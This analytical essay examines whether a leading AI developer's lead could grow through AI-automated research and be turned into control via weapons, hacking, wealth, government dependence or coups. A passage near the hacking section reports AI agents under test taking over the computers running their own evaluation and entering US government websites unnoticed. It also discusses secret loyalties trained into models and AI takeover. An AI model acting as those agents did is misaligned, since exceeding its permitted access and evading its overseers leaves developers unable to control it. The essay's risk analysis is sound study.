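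### What developers have to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is the law that deals most directly with internal deployment. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. They must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of these models. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

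The summaries cover risk rather than capability, and they are exempt from California's public records law, so rivals and voters don't see them. The act doesn't require a company to announce that it has finished a model, give the date, or compare the model with those on sale. A company must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others, so a model kept inside the company doesn't need one.

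The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Most of its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the European market. According to its recitals, the explanatory notes that guide how courts read it, a company's use of its own model for purely internal processes need not count as placing it on the market, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that only helps to design its successor might well fall under this exception.

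Voluntary arrangements give outsiders more access to the companies. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. The METR researchers working inside Anthropic could in principle find out how long it keeps models before release. But calculating a lead also requires knowing the rival's delay, so OpenAI and Google would have to give outsiders the same access, and the evaluators would have to be free to compare what they saw. Cotra's proposal that companies sell any model they use internally would reduce the need for such inspections, since internal models would then appear in public tests.

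### The data that would show true leads

An outsider would need three dates for every frontier model: when it first reached a given score, when the company began using it for research, and when customers got it. The score would have to come from a test that an independent group ran on every developer's models and that no developer had seen in advance. With those dates for two rivals, anyone could use the sum above to calculate the true lead.

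It would also help to know how much compute each company gives its internal model. A company that runs a slightly better model on a million chips may gain more from it than one that tries out a much better model on a thousand.

Companies would object that these dates reveal their plans. An agency could address most of that concern by collecting the dates in confidence and publishing only the gaps in months, after a delay. Publication would also carry a risk, because a developer that learns it is four months behind may take more risks to catch up, though it might equally be reassured if it had thought it was much further behind.

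Until somebody collects such data, outsiders can put a lower limit on some delays. By 22 November, OpenAI had a model that scored 0.73 on the company's own measure. If it releases a model with that score in late March, it will have kept that capability to itself for at least four months.

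## Does AI research done by AI widen a lead?

The followers' best released models are about half a year behind the leader's, but that figure comes from a period when people still directed most AI research. Once AI does the research, the developer with the best AI also has the best researchers, so its progress speeds up. Followers keep learning from the leader's products, publications and former staff, which speeds up their progress too. The lead grows only if the first effect is stronger.

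### Feedback against diffusion

Let G be the leader's capability lead, in points on some scale. Each point of lead adds f points a year to the leader's progress, because better AI does better research (*feedback*). Each point also adds d points a year to the follower's progress, because the follower has more to copy (*diffusion*). The lead therefore changes by (f − d) × G points a year. In this example, the leader starts 10 points ahead and f is 0.5 in both cases.

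| Year | Lead if d = 0.2 | Lead if d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 13 | 8 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 22.0 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 37.1 | 3.3 |

The leader's AI is equally good at research in both columns, so all of the difference comes from copying. A forecast that AI will make research much faster is therefore little help in predicting leads unless it also covers how fast rivals copy the leader.

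Feedback, f, includes only the help that rivals can't get elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell their coding tools, and a follower that rents the leader's best model gets much the same help as the leader. If the leader stops selling that model, f rises because only the leader can use the model, and d falls because rivals can no longer distil it. A lead that was shrinking could then start to grow.

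### When does a speed-up keep itself going?

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that it might not, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last, or research may run short of something that AI can't supply. They ask when AI could reach *self-sustaining acceleration*, where it keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs.

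Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. A developer that doubles the efficiency of its software can then do twice as much research on the same chips. If doubling all the research done so far yields more than one doubling of software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and if it yields less than one, each takes longer. The table is based on the assumptions that the first doubling takes two months and that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work.

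| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | Months taken by the first four doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 30 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 | 5.1 |

The best-known estimates of how much automation could speed up AI research come from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), reports that they put the current doubling time of AI software at about six months and thought automation could plausibly make progress three to six times faster, which would shorten the doubling time to one to two months. Aschenbrenner had claimed more in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, where hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers make a decade's algorithmic progress in a year or less. He takes that progress to be at least a factor of 100,000, which implies a doubling about every three weeks.

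Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the process could sustain itself today. They multiply three quantities, and the answer is yes if the product is greater than one:

- The return to research, meaning the percentage growth in software efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- The gain in research effort from one more point of capability on Epoch AI's index. They have almost no direct evidence for this number.
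- The gain in capability from better software. In their estimate, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points double the research effort, or about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues base a rough estimate on a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the best Claude model of February 2025, when the evidence for any benefit was inconclusive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, 4.5 extra points would increase research effort by only about half, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

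This conclusion is fragile. It assumes that software efficiency grows threefold a year, a figure from a 2024 study of the first stage of training. Another cited estimate, covering all stages, is tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, below the 9% figure. With a twofold productivity gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the 9% figure would instead be about 4%, below both thresholds. Research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold this year, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again.

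In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper also predicts that the gain per point will keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold also affects whether a lead in capability grows or shrinks if two developers have equal and constant staff and chips and learn nothing from each other. Below the threshold, harder problems slow the leader down more than its better AI speeds it up, so the follower gradually closes the gap. Above it, the gap widens, and copying would have to be fast enough to offset this. The leader's time lead stays the same in both cases. To increase it, the leader needs another advantage, such as more chips or secrets that help it find new ideas.

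### Experiments still need chips

An AI company that automated its research could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI researcher as good as the top human researchers. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Davidson's view that the top human researchers behind today's biggest advances may number only in the double digits.

But those researchers would need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a developer's chips can handle 1,000 large experiments a month, a million AI researchers may choose better experiments, but they can't run more of them unless they find ways to make each one use less compute. Nobody knows how far better choices can make up for a lack of compute. Two of Cunningham's colleagues on the paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl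 Wu, had tried to find out from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms for the first stage of training brought gains of about 2.5 times a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5 times at small scale. If progress depends on scale like this, a developer that stopped adding chips might soon have algorithms it couldn't make full use of. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation, that researchers looked for methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more chips. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different methods.

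AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose building a model takes two steps costing $50 million each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, less than a twofold gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect such *growth spurts*, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to measure, and further progress then depends on the rest. AI might also become much better at narrow tasks such as optimising code without improving as quickly at the broader skills the economy needs.

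If experiments are the bottleneck, a leader gains less from having better AI and more from having more chips. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025, so neither could easily pull away from the other. American developers have far more compute than Chinese ones, so a compute bottleneck would help the Americans keep their lead.

### A whole industry can speed up together

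*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. If the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. According to the abstract, a developer could pass this level before anyone noticed faster progress, and progress can also be rapid below it.

When rivals learn from each other, an industry may be above the critical level even if no single developer is. Suppose that every 10 points a developer gains lead to 7 more points for itself and 4 for its rival in the next cycle. On its own, a developer that starts with a 10-point advance would gain 7 points, then 4.9, then 3.4, and its progress would die out. If it has a rival and each learns from the other, their combined gains are 10, 11 and then 12.1 points, so the industry accelerates. But the leader gains only 3 points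 more than its rival in the next cycle and 0.9 more in the one after, and its total lead levels off at about 14 points. As progress speeds up, those 14 points would amount to a shorter and shorter lead in time.

### RAND's two blocs

Sytsma's RAND study puts feedback and diffusion into a model of whole economies. A leading bloc competes with a following bloc, and each has AI that can replace human workers completely. Three gaps change over time: the quality of the AI, how widely each economy uses it, and how much hardware each has to run it on. Once the leader's initial advantage has faded, the quality gap X follows the equation

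dX/dt = λX + βZ

where Z is the gap in effective use and β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI. The number λ combines the two opposing effects, so it plays the part of f − d. If λ is negative, the follower catches up faster than the leader's better AI can pull away. If it is positive, the quality gap feeds on itself.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters and followed each for 20 years. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to higher productivity either quickly or slowly. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If both started with equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades to reach that ratio.

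| Length of head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Sytsma's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, rounds this to between 40% and 60%. The two blocs were converging in another 20–24% of runs. In the remaining runs, the gap was on course to widen but had not reached 100-fold by year 20. A longer head start made the final gap bigger but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

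The leader could reach the 100-fold gap in three ways:

- **Intelligence explosion.** Better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than diffusion helps the follower. This accounted for 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached the threshold, or 96%. The median time was about 10 years, though some runs took only three.
- **Hardware moat.** The leader invests its extra income in more hardware, uses more AI, learns from that use and earns still more. This happened in 80 runs.
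- **Development flywheel.** Using AI produces data that improves it, and better AI gets more use. Only two runs got there by this route alone, because growing use normally ran into a hardware shortage.

The last two take about 14.5 years at the median and don't require AI to speed up its own research. A country could therefore fall permanently behind even if everybody had access to similar models. This adds to the argument about decisive leads, which usually starts with an intelligence explosion.

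Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times richer. *Full-stack denial* slows the leader's research and hardware expansion. *Ecosystem containment* limits how widely the leader's AI spreads, for example by keeping it out of allied markets. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that the strong version of each policy prevented by year 20.

| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
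|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

With an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it began early, but that share dropped quickly with delay. Sytsma concludes that a weak early response works better than a strong late one. Timing mattered less against the two slower routes, where strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points.

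### How much the simulations prove

Much of the 40–60% result follows from the range of values Sytsma chose for λ. He drew it from −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely, so 62.5% of the draws were positive before the simulation began. If he had used −0.50 to 0.30, only 37.5% would have been positive.

The upper limit of 0.50 rests on Forethought's estimates and two assumptions that Sytsma makes for simplicity. He starts from a fourfold speed-up and assumes that half of software progress affects the overall quality of AI and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after the follower copies the leader. If only a twentieth remained, the limit would be about 0.1. The disagreement is about how much remains, and the study does not measure it.

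His finding that little works against an intelligence explosion also depends on the policies he tested. Even strong denial lowers λ by only 0.06, so a run with λ at 0.30 continues at 0.24. A policy that slowed the leader's research much more might work better. The 96% figure is also somewhat inflated, because he classified every run with a positive λ as an "intelligence explosion" even if the hardware moat had contributed.

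Sytsma acknowledges other limits: the model measures only income, leaves out military power, allies and the possibility that people lose control of the AI, and keeps its parameters constant for 20 years. He notes that if a bigger gap made catching up easier, the gap could grow very large but stay finite instead of widening forever. He presents the results as a description of how the competition could work under idealised conditions, not a calibrated forecast.

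The model also fits countries better than companies, and a result for the United States and China doesn't necessarily apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies recruit from the same pool of researchers and can rent from the same cloud providers, so diffusion between them is probably much faster than between hostile blocs.

### How much of the research AI does now

AI's role in AI research has grown quickly. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company introduced its Claude Code tool. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also cite OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

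A chart from OpenAI, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, shows that its median researcher's daily AI use cost close to zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the jump came when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, for several weeks OpenAI had a better research assistant than its rivals could rent, and that kind of private feedback could widen a lead.

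These figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. If writing code takes a third of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, research gets only 50% faster. More lines of code may not mean more useful code. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Technical workers in METR's survey estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, far below the figure from Anthropic's staff. An earlier trial found that AI had made experienced programmers slower.

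Results from tests of AI research ability are mixed. Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in a research project, and Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Recent models also beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they still fail most complex debugging tasks. Two developers ran these tests, each on its own models.

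AI can also complete increasingly long tasks. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) puts their length at about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. He thinks this matters because much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours. AI could then do many of those tasks, but somebody still has to decide which ones are worth doing.

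The recent speed-up on Epoch AI's index may be an early sign of faster progress overall. But the speed-up covers only seven months, and developers have also been adding chips quickly, so it doesn't show self-sustaining acceleration.

The followers have stayed around half a year behind. Diffusion seems to have kept pace so far when measured in time, but at the recent rate the same lag equals 12 or 13 points on the index instead of 7.

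### What insiders expect

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay from the American think tank FAI, predicted that AI would expand each frontier developer's effective workforce from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Neither forecast implies that any one developer would pull ahead of the others, since several could reach this stage at about the same time.

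Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 were more cautious. Experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of *effective compute*, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. They answered before most of this year's automation, so their estimates may now be too low.

Christiano gave three public lectures on the subject in November, which he and Wiblin published with an introduction. He expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. Soon afterwards, he thinks, there could be billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything.

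This is notable because he made the best-known case for a continuous takeoff, but it isn't necessarily a reversal, since even his "slow" takeoff was fast. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He warns of a takeover by AI systems themselves, and says that no quantitative model can supply its probability. His lectures are therefore better evidence that informed people expect an acceleration than that the acceleration will favour the leader.

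In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects. If research needs more chips, such cancellations would slow every American developer and help followers abroad.

### What would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues want developers to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and how quickly their software is becoming more efficient. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model helps research. A developer could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same compute for each team, and compare their progress. If a model one point better on Epoch AI's index consistently made teams at least 15% more productive, that would be strong evidence for self-sustaining acceleration. A cheaper option would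 be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their estimates would show how badly a shortage of chips holds research back.

A trial inside one company can't show whether its lead is growing, because that also depends on how fast its rivals learn. Measuring the lead would require tracking how far behind the rivals really are, including their unreleased models, while research speeds up. Suppose the frontier is moving twice as fast at the end of 2027 as it is now. If the closest rivals are still six months behind, the lead will be the same in time but twice as large in capability. If they are a year behind, and the reason isn't simply that the leader has more chips than before, AI research done by AI will have widened the lead in both senses.

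## Could a leading developer turn its lead into control?

Even if AI research widens a lead until one developer's systems are far better than anyone else's, that developer would still be a company that rents its computers and pays taxes. 80,000 Hours points out that no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income, and that no country earns more than a quarter. To control the world, the leading developer would need a way to use its better software to gain power over people who don't want to obey.

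### New weapons

The most obvious way to turn a lead into control is to invent a weapon that nobody can resist. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of success. A state with *subnuclear dominance* could subdue its enemies in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. Only a *strategic monopoly*, which would remove that fear, would amount to a decisive strategic advantage. To get one, a state might need sensors that reveal submarines anywhere in the ocean, a way to find every mobile missile launcher, or a defence that stops whatever missiles are left.

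Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness argues that superintelligence would probably make even this possible. Better sensors would find the submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. As a small preview, he cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99% of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted.

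That success rate would be far too low against nuclear weapons. If 1% of 300 warheads got through, that would be three warheads, each of which could destroy much of a city. For a 95% chance of stopping all 300, the leader could let no more than about one warhead in 5,800 get through, assuming that each interception succeeds or fails independently. The leader would also have to trust that figure without having tested the system against a real attack.

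The leading developer could instead try to kill the people who would order a retaliation. Aschenbrenner imagines small drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader with instant death. But nuclear states have prepared since the Cold War for attacks that kill their leaders. Each British missile submarine, for example, carries sealed instructions from the prime minister on what to do if an attack wipes out the government.

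Most of these weapons also need factories. Aschenbrenner expects an industrial expansion as robots build more robots. The advantage of a short lead would then depend on how fast the factories multiply. If production doubles every D months and the follower's production grows the same way L months later, the leader always produces 2^(L/D) times as much as the follower.

| Production doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
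|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

A developer with a six-month lead could outproduce its nearest rival a hundredfold only if its factories doubled about every four weeks. Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that economic growth would reach tens of percent a year. At 50% a year, output doubles about every 20 months, so a six-month lead would give the leader only about a fifth more output than its rival. A lead of months is therefore much too short for any plan that needs overwhelming numbers of machines, unless the machines multiply far faster than even Aschenbrenner expects.

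A company would have a harder time than a state, because it would have to buy explosives and test missiles without its government stopping it. The nearest thing to a private military advantage today is probably in space. In a Forethought podcast episode (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX's Starship rocket, once flying, could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. They consider whether that could break nuclear deterrence, for example through interceptors in orbit. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, using lasers from the ground, or attacking launch sites.

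SpaceX also owns a frontier developer, SpaceXAI, but SpaceXAI doesn't have the best models. SpaceX needs permission to operate, including licences that the Federal Communications Commission can refuse. On 25 November the commission allowed it to launch up to a million satellites for a computing system in orbit, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires* (2026).

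### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States alone had the most powerful weapon in the world for four years, between its first atomic bomb test in July 1945 and the Soviet Union's in August 1949. This monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe, supporting a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockading West Berlin.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. It had about a dozen in mid-1947 and some fifty a year later, with few aircraft able to deliver them. The stockpile passed two hundred only around the end of 1949, when the monopoly was over. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile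 the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

The American government also didn't know how little time it had. Its intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953. The government also didn't want to start another world war. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, but the government never adopted the idea. In 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused.

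America's early lead in nuclear weapons is good evidence that a long lead in one highly destructive weapon doesn't automatically bring control. It is weaker evidence about what a determined leader could have done, since the United States never tried to conquer its rival. Superintelligence would also differ from the bomb because it could speed up every kind of military invention at once. But the United States had few bombs in 1947 mainly because it was short of nuclear material and trained assembly teams, and better physicists would not have fixed that quickly. An AI developer with excellent designs but no factories would have a similar problem.

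### A hundred hours in the desert

Aschenbrenner prefers the 1991 Gulf War as a guide. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers. The coalition still destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. Its weapons, which he notes weren't "godlike", included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

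The war shows that a lead of this size can make numbers almost irrelevant when two conventional armies fight in the open. But technology doesn't explain the whole result. The coalition had bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks before the ground war began, and its soldiers were much better trained. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

Winning the battle didn't give the coalition control of Iraq either. The coalition freed Kuwait and stopped, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. The United States and its allies overthrew him in about three weeks in 2003, then fought an insurgency for years.

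The biggest difference from the AI case is that the Gulf War coalition's lead was in weapons it already owned and knew how to use. If a developer's AI did 25 years of military research in three months, the developer would be like a country with the weapon designs of 1991 and the army of 1966. It would still have to build the tanks, aircraft and satellites, and train people or machines to operate them, before it could fight as the coalition did.

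### Breaking into other people's systems

Hacking is the fastest of the routes because it doesn't require building factories, so it is best suited to a lead of months. The developer would need an AI that could find unknown flaws in well-defended networks, enter many of them undetected, and then act in all of them at once. If its AI were far better than any defender's, the preparation might take only weeks.

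Events this year make the first part of this easier to believe. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano discusses a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers that ran their own evaluation. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, says that OpenAI's agents also got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the capital markets, and that OpenAI didn't notice at the time.

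Neither incident is much evidence that a developer could seize power this way. Nobody at OpenAI directed the agents to do these things, so the incidents suggest that a leading developer might have trouble controlling its own agents. Getting into a ministry's website also wouldn't give a developer control of the ministry.

The effects of a successful attack might not last long, because the victims can disconnect machines, restore backups and repair the flaws it revealed. Armed forces also keep some of their most important systems off public networks. Hendrycks and colleagues classify even an AI cyberweapon that wrecks a whole country's infrastructure as subnuclear, because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A company without soldiers would also be unable to send in troops while the other side was helpless.

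A leader would more plausibly use hacking against other AI developers. If a leader three months ahead could secretly set its rivals back by a year, its lead would grow to 15 months, which might be enough for one of the slower routes. But most of the closest rivals are American companies, so the leader would be committing serious crimes against companies in its own country. The FBI could investigate, and the rivals could tell each other about their setbacks. The plan would work only if the sabotage looked like ordinary bad luck, such as training runs that kept failing.

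### Getting rich enough to rule

A developer could also try to grow until governments depended on its money. This route is legal, at least at first, and requires only data centres and customers, but it is slow. Anthropic's revenue of $81 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output, and even that overstates the company's share, because some of the revenue pays for things that other companies made. Revenue would have to double about seven times to reach 10%, which would take seven years at one doubling a year. In Sytsma's simulations, the median run took about ten years for one bloc to become 100 times richer than another. In that time a government could tax the company, break it up or buy it.

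But governments don't always use the time they have. In a Bloomberg column summarised by the Bulgarian site Investor.bg, Gautam Mukunda compares AI companies with the British East India Company. Merchants founded it in 1600, and this private company came to rule an empire. It minted coins, collected taxes and ran courts. Its army of about 260,000 was roughly twice the size of Britain's, and the soldiers swore loyalty to the company rather than to the crown. In the 1770s, almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its money. Britain nationalised the company and took over its land and army only after the Indian rebellion of 1857.

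The East India Company is the best historical example of a company that used its wealth to become a government, but its circumstances were unusual. It took 165 years to win the right to tax Bengal, it conquered places thousands of miles from home, and the British state had given it a trading monopoly. The state was able to take its power back when it finally tried. By then the company had ruled large parts of India for about a century, and the famine of 1769–70, during which it raised taxes, had killed at least a million people.

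Mukunda sees signs that AI companies are also turning money into political influence. AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress, according to the summary. They backed different candidates, though, so their money partly cancelled out. If one developer had most of the industry's profits, it would have no rival donor with as much money.

### When everyone needs the leader's AI for protection

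Cotra worries that the police and the military might have to buy protection from the company they feared. This could happen without the company building anything secret. It would have to get its models into command systems, police forces and ministries, and customers would pay it to do so. This would probably take years, because governments buy slowly and have to rewrite old software.

Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, think tech companies have already begun to gain something like this control. They say governments increasingly work through systems built by private companies, and they give the example of Palantir, which sells software to armies, intelligence agencies, immigration services and police forces. In their view, the state still governs, but under conditions that companies create.

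The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows that an AI company can now refuse the most powerful military in the world. Anthropic would not let its models run fully autonomous weapons, and Mukunda describes the two sides as at war over it. But the department has other suppliers, including OpenAI, which signed a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. A refusal harms a government much less when a competitor's model is nearly as good.

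A government that stops using the leading developer's models must switch to a rival's less advanced ones. If the rival is three months behind, this is an inconvenience at today's pace of research. If AI research went ten times faster, those three months would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and the rival's model might be unable to stop attacks that the leader's could. The leader could then charge the government almost any price or demand favourable laws.

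Even then, the developer would be better able to block decisions than to give orders. The government could send soldiers to the data centres and order the staff to keep the service running, provided its own weapons and communications didn't rely on the same models. Keeping a second supplier connected and tested would be a cheap defence.

### Taking over a state from within

A developer that couldn't defeat its government might try to capture it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from April 2025, identifies three dangers. AI systems in the armed forces or the administration might be loyal to one person rather than to the law. Someone at the developer might train AI systems to have *secret loyalties* that other people can't detect. A small group might have *exclusive access* to the best AI, which could help the group plan propaganda, find gaps in constitutional safeguards or design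 weapons.

In *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball argues that coups used to depend on the cooperation of many people, which AI could make unnecessary. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) describes the same dependence from the ruler's side. A dictator needs capable subordinates, but the most capable general is also the one best placed to overthrow him, so dictators often prefer loyal but mediocre people and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that dictators could use AI to escape this dilemma, either by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

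Replacing soldiers and police would take a very large number of robots, which would again require factories to build them. Monitoring soldiers and police takes only software, as does much office work. The quickest version of this route would therefore be a takeover through advice, blackmail and legal manoeuvres, with human soldiers still obeying what looked like lawful orders. Apex AI, the imaginary company in 80,000 Hours' story, gains power in roughly this way over six years.

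A secret loyalty would have to survive that whole time. Suppose that each new generation of models gives auditors or honest employees a 20% chance of discovering the plot, and that the plotters need five generations before the state relies on their AI enough for them to take control. Their chance of getting that far undetected is only about one in three. If better audits raised the chance of discovery to 50% per generation, it would fall to about 3%. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) recommends oversight by several parties, openness about what developers train their models to do, and an end to unmonitored administrator access.

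A president or prime minister would find it much easier to seize control than a company head would. Such a leader already commands the army, can classify a project as secret and can order a developer to remove safeguards, but lacks the technical staff, which the developer could supply. An alliance between the two would have most of what a coup needs, and each would remove the other's main obstacle.

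### Would the government step in?

A developer's own government has the most direct means of stopping it. The government can inspect the company's computers, forbid certain uses, prosecute executives or take over the company. Data centres are large and need a great deal of electricity, so they are hard to hide, and they are easy to switch off if the company obeys.

The American government's record in 2026 leaves it less clear whether it would act. It has used its powers mostly on exports, through licences for chips that go abroad or that Chinese companies rent, and has been much gentler at home. On 29 September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House. Görgen points out that the accord recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and names no public authority that could receive reports or impose penalties.

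On 1 December, two committees of the House of Representatives interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, behind closed doors. Lawmakers afterwards raised concerns about whether Nvidia complies with export rules and whether Huang understands the threat from China. IBTimes UK reports that David Rothkopf, a former Clinton administration official, doubts that such scrutiny can do much to reduce the influence of technology executives.

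This is fairly strong evidence that the government isn't restraining the leading developers much at present. But we can infer little from it about what the government would do if it believed a company was preparing to seize power, since no president would welcome a competitor. The danger is that the government might recognize the threat too late. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. But he thinks the developer would quite likely lose control of its AI during a rapid intelligence explosion. His forecast is therefore a reason to worry that governments will react too slowly, but only a weak reason to expect a company to end up in charge.

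Nationalising the leading developer would keep a company from abusing its lead, but the government could then abuse it instead. A CBS interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he would give the technology to the government. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes his reply that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He would prefer some form of joint oversight by several democratic governments, which he says would take years to set up. He has an obvious interest in keeping his company, and Obsolete complains that he is deciding for everyone else to build such AI. His point about a single government is still sound, because nationalisation would give the best AI to people who already have an army.

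### Sabotage by other countries

Foreign governments might intervene before any developer gained control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's attempt to dominate through AI endangers every other state, whether the attempt succeeds or the state loses control of what it builds. Its rivals would therefore try to sabotage the project. They could secretly spoil its training runs or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. If every state expects this, that expectation should deter them all from trying to dominate. The paper calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and claims that it already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers.

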